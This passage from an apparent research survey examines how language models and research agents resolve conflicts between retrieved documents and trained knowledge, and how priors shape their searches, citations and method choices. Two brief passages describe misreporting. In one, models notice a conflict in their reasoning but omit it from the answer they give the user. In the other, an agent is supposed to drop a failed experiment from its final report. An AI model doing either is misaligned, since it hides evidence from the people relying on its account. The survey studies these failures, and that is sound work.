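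| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, best-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Every model was less likely to follow the document after committing to an answer, though the effect on Gemini was tiny. The commercial models barely reacted when the prompt only told them what they had said earlier, and GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time. The answer apparently had to appear as the model's own turn. But the two-turn version, where it did, also told the model that the new source disagreed, which may explain some of the drop.

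Claude was less likely to follow a document that contradicted a well-known fact. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. After committing to an answer, Claude followed the document on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the best-known ones. This would make sense if frequent exposure in training stores a fact more firmly, although the two largest Qwen3 models discussed earlier showed no such pattern for national capitals.

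The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect in most models. Claude followed the same false sentence every time when told to answer only from the document, but 7.6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. A line in an agent's system prompt could therefore determine in advance which source prevails in many conflicts.

The percentages come from trivia questions with one-sentence "documents", so they may not apply to research. A model's answer about a film director may rest on one memorised association, whereas its expectation that method M reduces sycophancy may draw on dozens of papers and an argument about why M works.

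Another experiment isolates the effect of showing a model its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it.

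Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' reactions with what probability theory recommends. Suppose a model's confidence in answer $B$ is $p$, and an adviser who is right a share $r$ of the time recommends the only alternative, $A$. The model's confidence in $B$ should then become

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

A model that assigns 80% probability to $B$ and gets the answer $A$ from an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower its probability for $B$ to about 63%, and so keep its answer. The models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. Seeing their earlier answer makes them more likely to keep it, while explicit criticism shifts them more than it should.

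A commitment can also affect answers to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" answer into the model's previous turn, for example to whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. The inserted answer shifted the next one in all 22 open models tested, even though the models hadn't chosen it. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations left at most 17% of the effect. The experiment didn't involve documents, but the result suggests that an agent that has called M promising might also judge M's cost or novelty differently.

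### Model size, wording and surrounding text

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on conflicts such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models relied more on memory across all six kinds of fact, though the strength of the trend varied between model families. Part of the reason is that small models often had no memorised answer. The smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not name any book's author even without a conflict. Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it made the instruction-tuned Ministral models keep memorised answers 21 percentage points more often and the Qwen3 models 13 points less often.

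Replacing the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the document's answer in every model, by a median of 19 points (range 1 to 57). This supports the coherence explanation for the older disagreement, although the coherent passage was compared with a single sentence, not with a passage containing a swapped name.

Irrelevant text sometimes also made models more likely to follow the false claim. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model. The same kind of text lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. Changing the form of the question, for example from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", had an even larger effect, shifting reliance on memory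 by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B.

A figure such as Claude's 99.1% therefore describes a model with a particular prompt. The same agent might accept a failure report in one project and disregard it in another because its tools format search results differently.

### Expert claims and unmentioned conflicts

The test closest to research findings uses expert-level questions. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) took questions in health, psychology and economics that five recent models all answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. The tested models mostly chose the article's answer, and they followed these articles more often than they followed the evidence in two existing test sets. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

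Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses mentioned one. Gemini and the two open models often identified it in their reasoning but not in the explanation they gave the user. Models that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but some still followed the article.

In research, failing to mention the contradiction may do more harm than choosing the wrong source, because a report that adopts a disputed claim without comment looks the same as one where all the evidence agreed.

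### Changed software interfaces

In most of these experiments the document is false, so a good model should reject it. Automated researchers more often need to do the opposite and accept a true, recent document over outdated knowledge. Software libraries provide a practical test of this because developers often change a library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions and parameters through which a program uses the library. A model that learned the old version must follow the new documentation to write working code, and researchers can run the code to check whether it works.

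Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all released after the knowledge cutoffs of the 11 models they tested. The developers had retired a function and recommended another in 45 cases, modified an existing function in 128, and added a new one in 97. Each model had to write a short program using the updated function, given a brief description of the change either alone or with full documentation.

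The researchers counted a program as adopting the change if it made any attempt to use the new interface. A language model made this judgement and agreed with human reviewers 91.4% of the time. The researchers then ran the adopting programs with the exact library version concerned.

| What the model received | Programs that adopted the change | Adopting programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.6% | 42.6% |
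| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

With full documentation, models ignored the change about 7% of the time, and only about 62% of all programs both adopted it and ran. Among the programs that adopted the change, the share that ran rose to about 74% when the models were asked to reason first and then check their own code.

It is harder to say how often the models kept outdated usage. Ashik and colleagues classified the failures only for this last, most helpful kind of prompt, under which 195 of 2,970 programs did not adopt the change. Of those 195, 16.4% used only the old interface and 12.3% mixed old and new, which together is about 2% of all programs. Another 42.1% of the failures ignored the update in some other way, and some of these also reverted to older usage. For example, GPT-4o mini used NumPy's older `unique` after being given the documentation for the new `unique_values`.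 Counting all three groups gives an upper figure of just under 5% of all programs.

For comparison, Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models with no information about the change used retired functions 25% to 38% of the time. The tasks were different, but documentation probably prevents most outright reversions.

Models had more trouble with smaller conflicts. They adopted 87.1% of modifications to existing functions, the lowest rate for any type of change, and often used the right function but ignored a change to its parameters. Among programs that adopted a change but failed to run, wrong parameters caused 26.6% of failures. Some of these errors may be left over from the old interface, and others may be simple misreadings. An agent using a research record could make the same kind of error if, for example, it accepted that M needs a new training procedure but kept the old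 learning rate because that detail seemed familiar.

All 11 models are old and most are small, so current agents should do better. The study also mixes two problems, since a newly added function doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

A model may also have learned several versions of a library and need to pick the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 programming problems, each specifying a library version, mostly from within the models' training period. Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, even though the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Letting the model see the error from a failed test and try again raised it to 63.4%. An agent that can run a quick experiment therefore has another way to settle a conflict, but a flawed research plan may take days to fail and will not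 produce an error message.

Training can also improve how a model uses documentation. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) recommends using documents to supply details that change, and fine-tuning to teach models to select and apply those details. The benefit of fine-tuning carried over to unfamiliar interfaces mainly when the model also had their documentation.

### An agent that has already stated a plan

None of these experiments had an agent write a research plan and then read a record containing evidence against the plan, so the predictions here are inferences from simpler tasks.

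Suppose an agent writes that it will use M to reduce sycophancy in B, then finds a log of an experiment in which M failed to do so. The trivia results suggest that the agent will usually accept the logged result, but less often than if it had read the log before writing the plan. It is probably least likely to accept the result when M is a famous method, the log is a single line, and the plan is still in its context as something it wrote. If the log is phrased as a direct criticism of the plan, the agent may instead overreact and drop a good idea because of one badly run experiment.

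An agent may accept the report and still not change course. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents typically settled on their eventual action about halfway through their reasoning. Sentences about the state of the world made up 68% of the reasoning before that point and 29% after it. This drop isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent has less need to examine its surroundings once it has decided. But a record that arrives after the decision may get less attention.

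Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents with search and coding tools questions on which the underlying model was confident and wrong. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer most often first appeared in the opening tenth of the run, but the agent did not use it. The agents also rarely admitted doubt; on one set of questions, an agent running on GPT-5 did so in only 1.6% of its wrong answers. Instructing it to consider other readings and name unresolved conflicts raised this to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

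A planning agent might therefore note that M failed in B, continue with a slightly altered version of M, and leave the failure out of its final report. The best precaution is probably to have agents read the relevant records before they propose anything. The August agents of Chen and colleagues did this at the start of every round, though their memory files still showed them their earlier attempts. If a plan already exists, a fresh session could compare it with the record without being told who wrote the plan, much as Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer.

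Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same failure report either before or after they write a plan, then counting how many plans still include the failed method.

### Weighing both sources by confidence

An agent that always follows documents will repeat their errors, and one that always trusts its training will miss new results. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule of this kind can work well everywhere. They score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0. If a share $\pi$ of documents are right, a fixed rule's expected score is

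$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when documents are right and $S(0)$ its score when they are wrong. Always following the document earns 0.8 on average if 90% of documents are right, but −0.5 if only 25% are. A system that knows $\pi$ can switch strategies and do at least as well at every value.

When the two sources disagree, the odds that the document is right and the model wrong depend on two things:

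$$\log \frac{P(\text{document right} \mid E)}{P(\text{model right} \mid E)} = \log \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} + \log \frac{P(E \mid \text{document right})}{P(E \mid \text{model right})}$$

Here $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are how often the document and the model are right in such conflicts, and $E$ is the evidence about the specific case. The disagreement can be just as large whichever source is wrong, so its size is not useful evidence. AdaCAD, an existing method, still gives the document more influence as the disagreement grows. Pham and Tran tested it with false documents on questions the model could answer by itself. The model gave a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time without it.

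Their own system first prompts the model six times for notes on what it learned in training about the document's claims. A note that appears in most of the six attempts is more likely to reflect something the model learned than a guess. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, and the model then lists the document's content separately from what it learned. A second trained component, the selector, assigns a probability to each candidate answer, and the system answers only if the highest probability exceeds 50%.

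The operator supplies an estimate of $\pi$, and the system adjusts the probability $P$ of any answer that comes from the document:

$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and $\pi_0$ is the share of correct documents in the selector's training data, 25%. If the selector estimates a 40% chance that a log's claim is correct, and the operator knows that 75% of the logs in this database are correct, the estimate rises to about 86%.

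On Pham and Tran's own test questions, with intact documents in a quarter of cases, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and the best alternative scored 29.4. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Much of the benefit came from the notes. On questions the model could answer unaided, it was right only 8.2% of the time when it read a false document and was simply allowed to use its own knowledge, compared with 67.0% for the full system. Stating what it knows can therefore protect a model from a bad document, although it can also make an agent stick to a bad plan. Unlike in the agent's case, each statement here comes with an estimate of its reliability.

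The system did less well on unfamiliar material. In a test where 89% of documents contained altered facts, it beat most alternatives, but with a Llama model it lost to a method that didn't use the documents. On that test, the selector gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. On legal questions that the Qwen model mostly got wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0, while the model reading the documents in the ordinary way scored 11.4.

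To use this approach on research records, an operator would have to estimate how often the records are right, perhaps by replicating a sample of them, and retrain the selector on such records. The approach would suit conflicts over older methods that the model knows well, but it would add little for a finding published after the knowledge cutoff, because the model has no reliable answer to compare with the document.

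## Do trained priors decide what research agents look for?

Trained priors seem to influence what research agents look for, but few experiments separate that influence from the effects of an agent's instructions, its search tools and what it has already read. Models usually accept a document that contradicts their trained answer, so a retrieved record can correct a mistaken prior. But the agent has to look for that record, and the mistaken prior partly determines what it looks for.

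Suppose training has left an agent expecting method M to reduce sycophancy in any model. When asked to reduce it in model B, the agent may see no need to search. If it does search, it will probably look for advice on applying M, which will bring up tutorials and success stories. A log showing that M failed in B may be far down the list, and the agent has little reason to open it. An agent that already suspected a problem would search for failures of M and find the log quickly, but it would need the log less.

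Modest biases at each step can have a large combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the trusting agent has a 50% chance of searching, then a 30% chance of seeing the log in its results, then a 40% chance of opening it. It will read the log 6% of the time. If the suspicious agent's chances are 90%, 80% and 80%, it will read the log 58% of the time.

### Whether to search at all

Encouraging agents to read the literature may not be enough to make them do it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five research tasks built from prominent 2025 conference papers. Each task keeps the paper's datasets, scoring code and earlier methods but omits its new method, and an agent has to devise one of its own. The agents could search the web and follow citations in a database of academic papers. Their instructions strongly encouraged them to look for inspiration in the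 literature, but they rarely did. They usually settled on one approach early and made small changes to it.

This finding comes from reading the logs of more than 35 runs, mostly by agents using GPT-5. Garikaparthi and colleagues do not report how many searches the agents made. Trained priors may be only part of the explanation. The agents also had the code for the earlier methods, which often influenced their choice of approach. Searching may also have been of little use, because the researchers blocked 160 web addresses and limited web search to material from before October 2024 to keep agents from finding the missing method. The agents could therefore probably find little that was newer than their training data.

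It is also unclear how much reading would have helped. In a separate test, Garikaparthi and colleagues described the core idea of the missing method to the agent, which is about the best a literature search could have achieved. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, this made almost no difference. On a task about processing materials-science text, the agent reached 83% of the published score with the hint, compared with 49% in the best of three runs without it. Even with the hint, it did worse than the earlier methods it had been given. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that these agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them.

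A firm requirement seems to work better than encouragement. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it designed a neural network for recognising images. Most image transformers apply attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input, across positions in the image. This network was allowed to apply attention only across channels, the separate features that a network computes for each position. The agent's training data would have contained far more about the standard design.

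For its first 42 hypotheses, the agent had no access to the literature and cited no papers. The researchers then gave it search tools and required every hypothesis to cite a specific earlier result or be labelled as the agent's own extrapolation. In the next phase, the agent cited at least 24 papers. The share of hypotheses that changed the network's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%, but the success rate barely changed, going from 36% to 38%. When they added the search tools, the researchers also authorised code changes and asked for new mechanisms, so the effect of reading is uncertain. But the citation requirement got the agent to consult papers, as did the August study's rule that every proposal needed at least five references.

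### Queries that contain a guess

Once an agent searches, its prior can affect the wording of the query. This is easiest to see in query expansion, where a language model writes a passage that might answer the question and the system searches for documents resembling it. In one such method, HyDE, the system represents the original query $q$ and the generated passage $d$ as vectors, lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and searches with the average:

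$$v = \frac{g(q) + g(d)}{2}$$

Here $g$ is the function that turns text into a vector. The model's guess therefore contributes as much to the search as the question does. If the question is what M does in model B and the model writes a plausible account of M succeeding, the search shifts towards accounts of success.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested whether such guesses help when the model does not already know the answer. They had seven language models, mostly from 2024, write passages to expand searches for evidence about factual claims. They checked whether each passage contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence, which would suggest that the model had learned that evidence in training. In SciFact, one of their datasets, systems check scientific claims against 5,183 paper abstracts. The table shows how much of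 the correct evidence appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages. Query2doc is a similar method that adds the generated passage to a keyword search.

| Search method | All claims | Passage matched the evidence | Passage did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 51.2% | – | – |
| Keyword search with Query2doc | 55.1% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Vector search | 55.1% | – | – |
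| Vector search with HyDE | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

Expansion helped overall, but when the passage didn't match the evidence, results were worse than the average for ordinary search. Wrong guesses may not be the cause, since those claims may have been harder to begin with, and Yoon and colleagues don't report how ordinary search performed on them. Still, the results suggest that expansion is least useful for niche or new findings, the ones an agent most needs to retrieve.

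Research agents often send short queries instead of whole passages, but a short query can also contain a guess. The agent in the earlier example was guessing when it looked for Idaho's state bird in India. An agent that searches for "best learning rate for M" has also assumed that M is worth using.

### Familiar papers

The image-network agent also relied repeatedly on a small set of familiar, well-cited papers when it searched the literature, and seldom used newer or less-cited work. Safdar and Saadeldin tried to separate the biases that came from their workflow from those that came from the model, and rated each contribution as minor, moderate or primary.

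| Behaviour | Due to the workflow | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Building every hypothesis on the current best design | Primary | Minor |
| Developing only one design at a time | Primary | None |
| Adjusting settings when structural changes were allowed | Moderate | Moderate |
| Avoiding risk after a bold idea failed | None | Primary |
| Returning to familiar literature | None | Primary |

The researchers think the workflow caused most of the agent's preference for small steps. The workflow kept a change only if it beat the current best design, which pushes any agent towards gradual improvement. In the last phase, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different kind of design, then proposed another variation on the one it had. It also ignored several directions named in its research brief, so having an idea in its context did not ensure that the agent would pursue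 it.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's preference for familiar papers entirely to the model, because no instruction called for it. The evidence for this is weak. The search tools may have ranked well-known papers first, and the requirement to cite earlier work may have favoured safe choices. The study covers one run and does not count how often the agent returned to each paper. Safdar and Saadeldin themselves offer this attribution as a hypothesis for others to test.

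The same agent did overcome one prior without reading anything. Transformers usually run several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and in standard image transformers more heads generally help. The agent tried multiple heads twice, but accuracy fell by 1.13 and 0.36 percentage points, so it kept a single head. Experiments can correct a prior when a search does not, but the agent has to run a failed experiment that someone else may already have recorded.

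There is stronger evidence that models favour familiar papers when they suggest references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields. The median verified reference had 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields had 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the verified references were open access, perhaps because training data contains more text from papers that anyone can read. The check may exaggerate the preference for famous work, because it excludes references that don't exist, and models probably make more mistakes when recalling obscure papers.

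Human authors also favor famous papers, but less than models do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared references that people chose with references that models filled in for the same kind of citation. The models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. Their preference for influential papers was strongest when the citation endorsed a claim and weaker when it offered a contrast. An agent might therefore be more likely to choose an obscure failure report, but only if it is already looking for contrary evidence.

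### Choosing among the results

Priors may affect which papers an agent uses even when it has every relevant paper in front of it. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by removing the search step. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 prompts, they gave a model 30 of these papers at random and had it write a short article citing at most ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years at random and hid the citation counts.

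The 11 models tested each gave the most-cited tenth of the papers between 23.3% and 30.2% of their citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if they had chosen at random. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each appeared in about 30 prompts. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly favoured the same papers. Eight human experts completed 53 of the prompts, and their combined choices showed no such preference.

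The models weren't necessarily choosing badly. They may have recognised better papers, or learned from their training data what a frequently cited paper sounds like. One expert also did most of the human work. But even if a shared preference is reasonable on average, it could lead every agent on a team to pass over a failure log that doesn't read like a typical paper. Using several models would help only partly, since the best mixture that Alemohammad and colleagues found still had 55% of the excess concentration.

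The preference mattered only when the models had to choose. In pilot runs without the ten-paper limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. An agent that can read every entry in a small collection might therefore avoid much of the problem.

These models chose what to cite, which is not quite the same as choosing what to open. The closest test of whether an agent's beliefs affect what it opens is the small experiment described earlier, in which an agent that had accepted a wrong hint often didn't open the page that corrected the hint.

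### When early reading steers the search

What an agent reads first can influence what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how far this can make an agent's reading differ from the available evidence. They gave each document $i$ in a fixed pool of $N$ documents a score $Y_i$ from −1, for evidence on one side of a question, to 1, for evidence on the other. They then compared the average for the whole pool with the average for the documents the agent read:

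$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\theta}_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_{J_t}$$

$J_t$ is the document the agent read in round $t$, and $T$ is the number of rounds. If the pool is evenly split but the agent reads three documents in favour and one against, $\theta^*$ is 0 and $\hat{\theta}_{\text{read}}$ is 0.5. The agent's report could then have accurate citations throughout and still reach a misleading conclusion.

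The researchers tested how much the order of results mattered by running searches over the same pool with either the supporting or the opposing documents ranked first. One set of tests used 200 questions from medical reviews and two language models, and another used 36 debate topics and a publicly available research agent. In the debate test, both searches in each pair started with the same query. By the fourth round, the two searches were using different queries in 64% of pairs and had selected different sequences of documents in 75%.

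Xiao and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the pool's average from a biased search. In its basic form, the estimate is

$$\bar{m} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t} - m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

A separate model first predicts a score $m_i$ for every document, and $\bar{m}$ is the average prediction. The sum adjusts that average by how wrong the predictions were for documents the agent read. A document counts for more if the agent was unlikely to select it (a small $p_t$) or unlikely to keep searching until that round (a small $s_t$). $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, limits the noise from short searches. The table shows the average error and how much the estimate changed when the researchers reversed the order.

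| | Medical reviews | Debate topics |
|---|---|---|
| Error, using documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Error, after correction | 0.158 | 0.229 |
| Effect of order, using documents read | 0.245 | 0.585 |
| Effect of order, after correction | 0.148 | 0.075 |

The debate figures cover the first two documents in each search. Those documents supported a different conclusion from the full pool 49% of the time, and the correction reduced this to 31%. However, most of the reduction in error on the debate topics came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 without using anything the agent had read. The method also requires a known pool and a record of each document's chance of selection. An ordinary web search provides neither, though a laboratory could provide both for its own database of experiments.

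The experiment changed the order of the documents but not the models' training, so it is only indirect evidence about trained priors. A prior could plausibly act like a document the agent has read before its first query. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on reports that M works and another on reports that it fails, give both the same search tool, and compare their queries and the pages they open.

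### Rival hypotheses, browsing and monitoring

The best-tested remedy is to search under several hypotheses at once. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first examined why searches fail. Not finding the right direction early caused about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web questions, but only about 6% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The remedy should therefore help more with some kinds of work than others.

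On BrowseComp, agents did best when they investigated specific candidates and changed direction fairly often. The success rate was 25% for agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% for those that changed direction often without having specific candidates.

The researchers then built HypoSearch, in which a model proposes up to five hypotheses and a separate search explores each one with a limited budget. A final step compares the evidence from all the searches and either answers or proposes better hypotheses. On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% with a single search to 60.0%.

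Most of that gain came from searching more than once. Running five independent searches and taking the most confident answer reached 58.3%. All the scores on this test are multiples of one-sixtieth, so the remaining difference is probably a single question. Across three models and four benchmarks, HypoSearch beat the better of two five-search methods by 0.5 to 4.4 points. With one of the models, it also used about 35% fewer tool calls than five full searches. With only a few hypotheses, it sometimes did worse than independent searches.

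Zhou and colleagues did not test HypoSearch on research literature, where it may have a further weakness. The same model proposes all the hypotheses, so they may share its blind spots. A model that has never learned a reason to doubt M could propose five ways of applying M. An operator could reserve one search for evidence that the preferred method fails, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

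Training might also change how an agent searches. In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on either 80,000 recorded searches or the 10,000 that scored highest for specific candidates and changes of direction. The model trained on the smaller set did at least as well on the BrowseComp questions. The researchers did not train a model on 10,000 randomly chosen searches for comparison, so it is hard to know whether the selected habits explain the result.

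Wen and colleagues preferred browsing a collection for the April agents, but did not score it. Browsing needs no query, but the agent still chooses what to read. The models in the citation experiment did not have to write a query either, and they still kept choosing the same papers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose monitoring an agent's searches for signs that it is repeating itself. The monitor would track the entropy of recent queries and sources, much as researchers measure idea diversity, and the share of evidence that supports the agent's hypothesis. If entropy fell too low or the share of supporting evidence rose too high, the system would prompt the agent to try new vocabulary and look for contrary evidence.

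Wang and colleagues report no experiment on this proposal. High agreement may simply mean that the hypothesis is right, so the thresholds would have to be set carefully. The BrowseComp results suggest that telling an agent to vary its searches helps little unless it has something specific to look for. A useful prompt might be "Has anyone seen M fail in a model similar to B?"

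## Which route has more influence on the methods agents choose?

Retrieval and training data both influence the methods agents choose, but no study has yet compared their influence. The evidence suggests that what an agent reads mostly determines which problem it works on and where it starts, while its trained priors have more influence on the kind of solution it settles on. Agents often arrive at the same kind of solution, sometimes even after being given different ones to start from. An agent that reads a log recommendation to try an unusual alternative to method M may therefore try it but not keep working on it.

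This conclusion is tentative because most of these agents had trained on the same literature they were reading, and some could also see one another's results.

### Convergence in the two Anthropic studies

In April, Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents without assigning them directions. They had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy across the agents at each step. Entropy soon fell as the agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself.

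The agents shared a forum, so some of them may have copied an early success. But a result from the development phase suggests that training data influenced their choices. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent had tested them, and this pool leaned heavily towards self-training too. Generating more ideas and having models check and debate them reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Background material in the prompt could also have contributed to it.

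Chen and colleagues' August agents converged even more strongly. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods against power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with a 2024 technique that edits the internal direction associated with refusals.

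Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. That would explain why Claude Opus 4.8 settled on different methods for different failures, which a single habit of the model would not explain.

The study's rules also limited which methods agents could choose. Agents could not train on the output of a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used the target model's own output instead. Reinforcement learning was rare because training time was so short.

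In a further experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to imitating example answers, but allowed one additional technique that trains a model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself. An automatic check enforced these rules, which took up only a few lines of the briefing. Among the methods that preserved general abilities, 84% used the additional technique, so the rules largely determined which method the agents chose.

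Some of the convergence may be a sensible response to evidence. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

It is also unclear whether convergence did any harm. Across the ten failures, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, while diversity declined slightly but stayed around half its maximum. Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase was the productive one. But early improvements are usually the easiest to find, so the timing doesn't show that a broader search would have scored higher.

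### One template in ResearchGym

The ResearchGym agents also converged, although they had no shared forum. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the core ideas from more than 20 runs on the task of learning new categories without forgetting old ones. All followed one template, adapting the network through small added matrices and penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier categories. The agents gave their methods names like SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, which made minor variations look like separate inventions.

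Methods for the other tasks also followed task-specific templates. For explaining predictions about time series, four of the five methods were variants of integrated gradients, a standard way of tracing a prediction back to its inputs. For matching images with text, every method trained the model to make more confident matches.

The agents could not have copied one another, but every run on a task started from the same description and the same code for earlier methods. Their convergence could therefore come from shared context as well as shared training.

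Context could also replace the default approach, and a short description was enough if it specified what to build. When the researchers described the core idea of the missing method, agents tried to build it. On a reinforcement learning task, for example, an agent planned the suggested system for generating artificial training experience, but its generator never produced any data.

### Staying close to the starting papers

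In the largest study of how starting papers affect ideas, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models to generate 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields. Each idea started from five related "seed" papers published between 2020 and 2025. The models worked either from a single prompt or within one of four agent frameworks, which could also search for papers that already existed when the seeds came out. All the prompts asked for novel ideas.

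Tang and Yang represented the meaning of every idea and paper as a vector. The cosine distance between two vectors $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

It is zero when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Their first measure, exploration distance, is how far an idea $x_i$ lies from the average $c$ of its five seed papers. The second, exploration breadth, is the average distance between all pairs of the $n$ ideas in a research area:

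$$\text{distance}_i = d(x_i, c) \qquad\qquad \text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

A set of ideas can score high on one measure and low on the other. If every agent moved far from its seeds but arrived at the same ideas, distance would be high but breadth would be low.

| | Distance from seeds | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 |
| All generated ideas | 0.322 | 0.554 |
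| Single prompt, no search | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| Four frameworks with search | 0.313–0.382 | 0.541–0.570 |

For distance, the human papers were later papers that cited at least one seed paper. For breadth, they were seed papers from the same area.

The generated ideas stayed closer to their seed papers than later human work did, which suggests that the papers in a model's context strongly influence the ideas it generates. The comparison probably exaggerates this influence, because the models had to start from the five papers they were given, while a human paper may cite a seed paper only in passing.

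The frameworks that could search produced ideas further from the seeds than the single prompt did, but hardly broadened the range of ideas. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the seeds but had the lowest breadth, meaning they tended to be similar to one another. Shared priors or similar search results could explain this. Search wasn't the only difference from the single prompt, because the frameworks also had models criticise, discuss or rank ideas.

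Tang and Yang then used a language model to separate each idea's research question from its methods. Only 10.5% of ideas had a question that was absent from the seed papers, but 90.4% introduced a new method. The questions therefore seem to have come from the seed papers, and the methods from trained knowledge or other papers the agent had found. The criterion for a new method may have been easy to meet, since an idea could list several methods.

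Using several models did not add much variety. On average, ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart, still less than the human figure. Kong and colleagues discuss similar evidence from the study "Artificial Hivemind", which suggests that narrow clustering may be a structural property of current models that adding agents won't fix.

### Assigned directions and human ideas

If agents converge on similar methods by default, one remedy is to give them different starting directions. This worked in April, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The directions were deliberately vague. One agent received a suggestion to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another received a suggestion to reweight the training data. The directed team kept exploring different families of method and reached a performance gap recovered of 0.97.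 The undirected team reached almost three times the human result of 0.23, or a little under 0.69.

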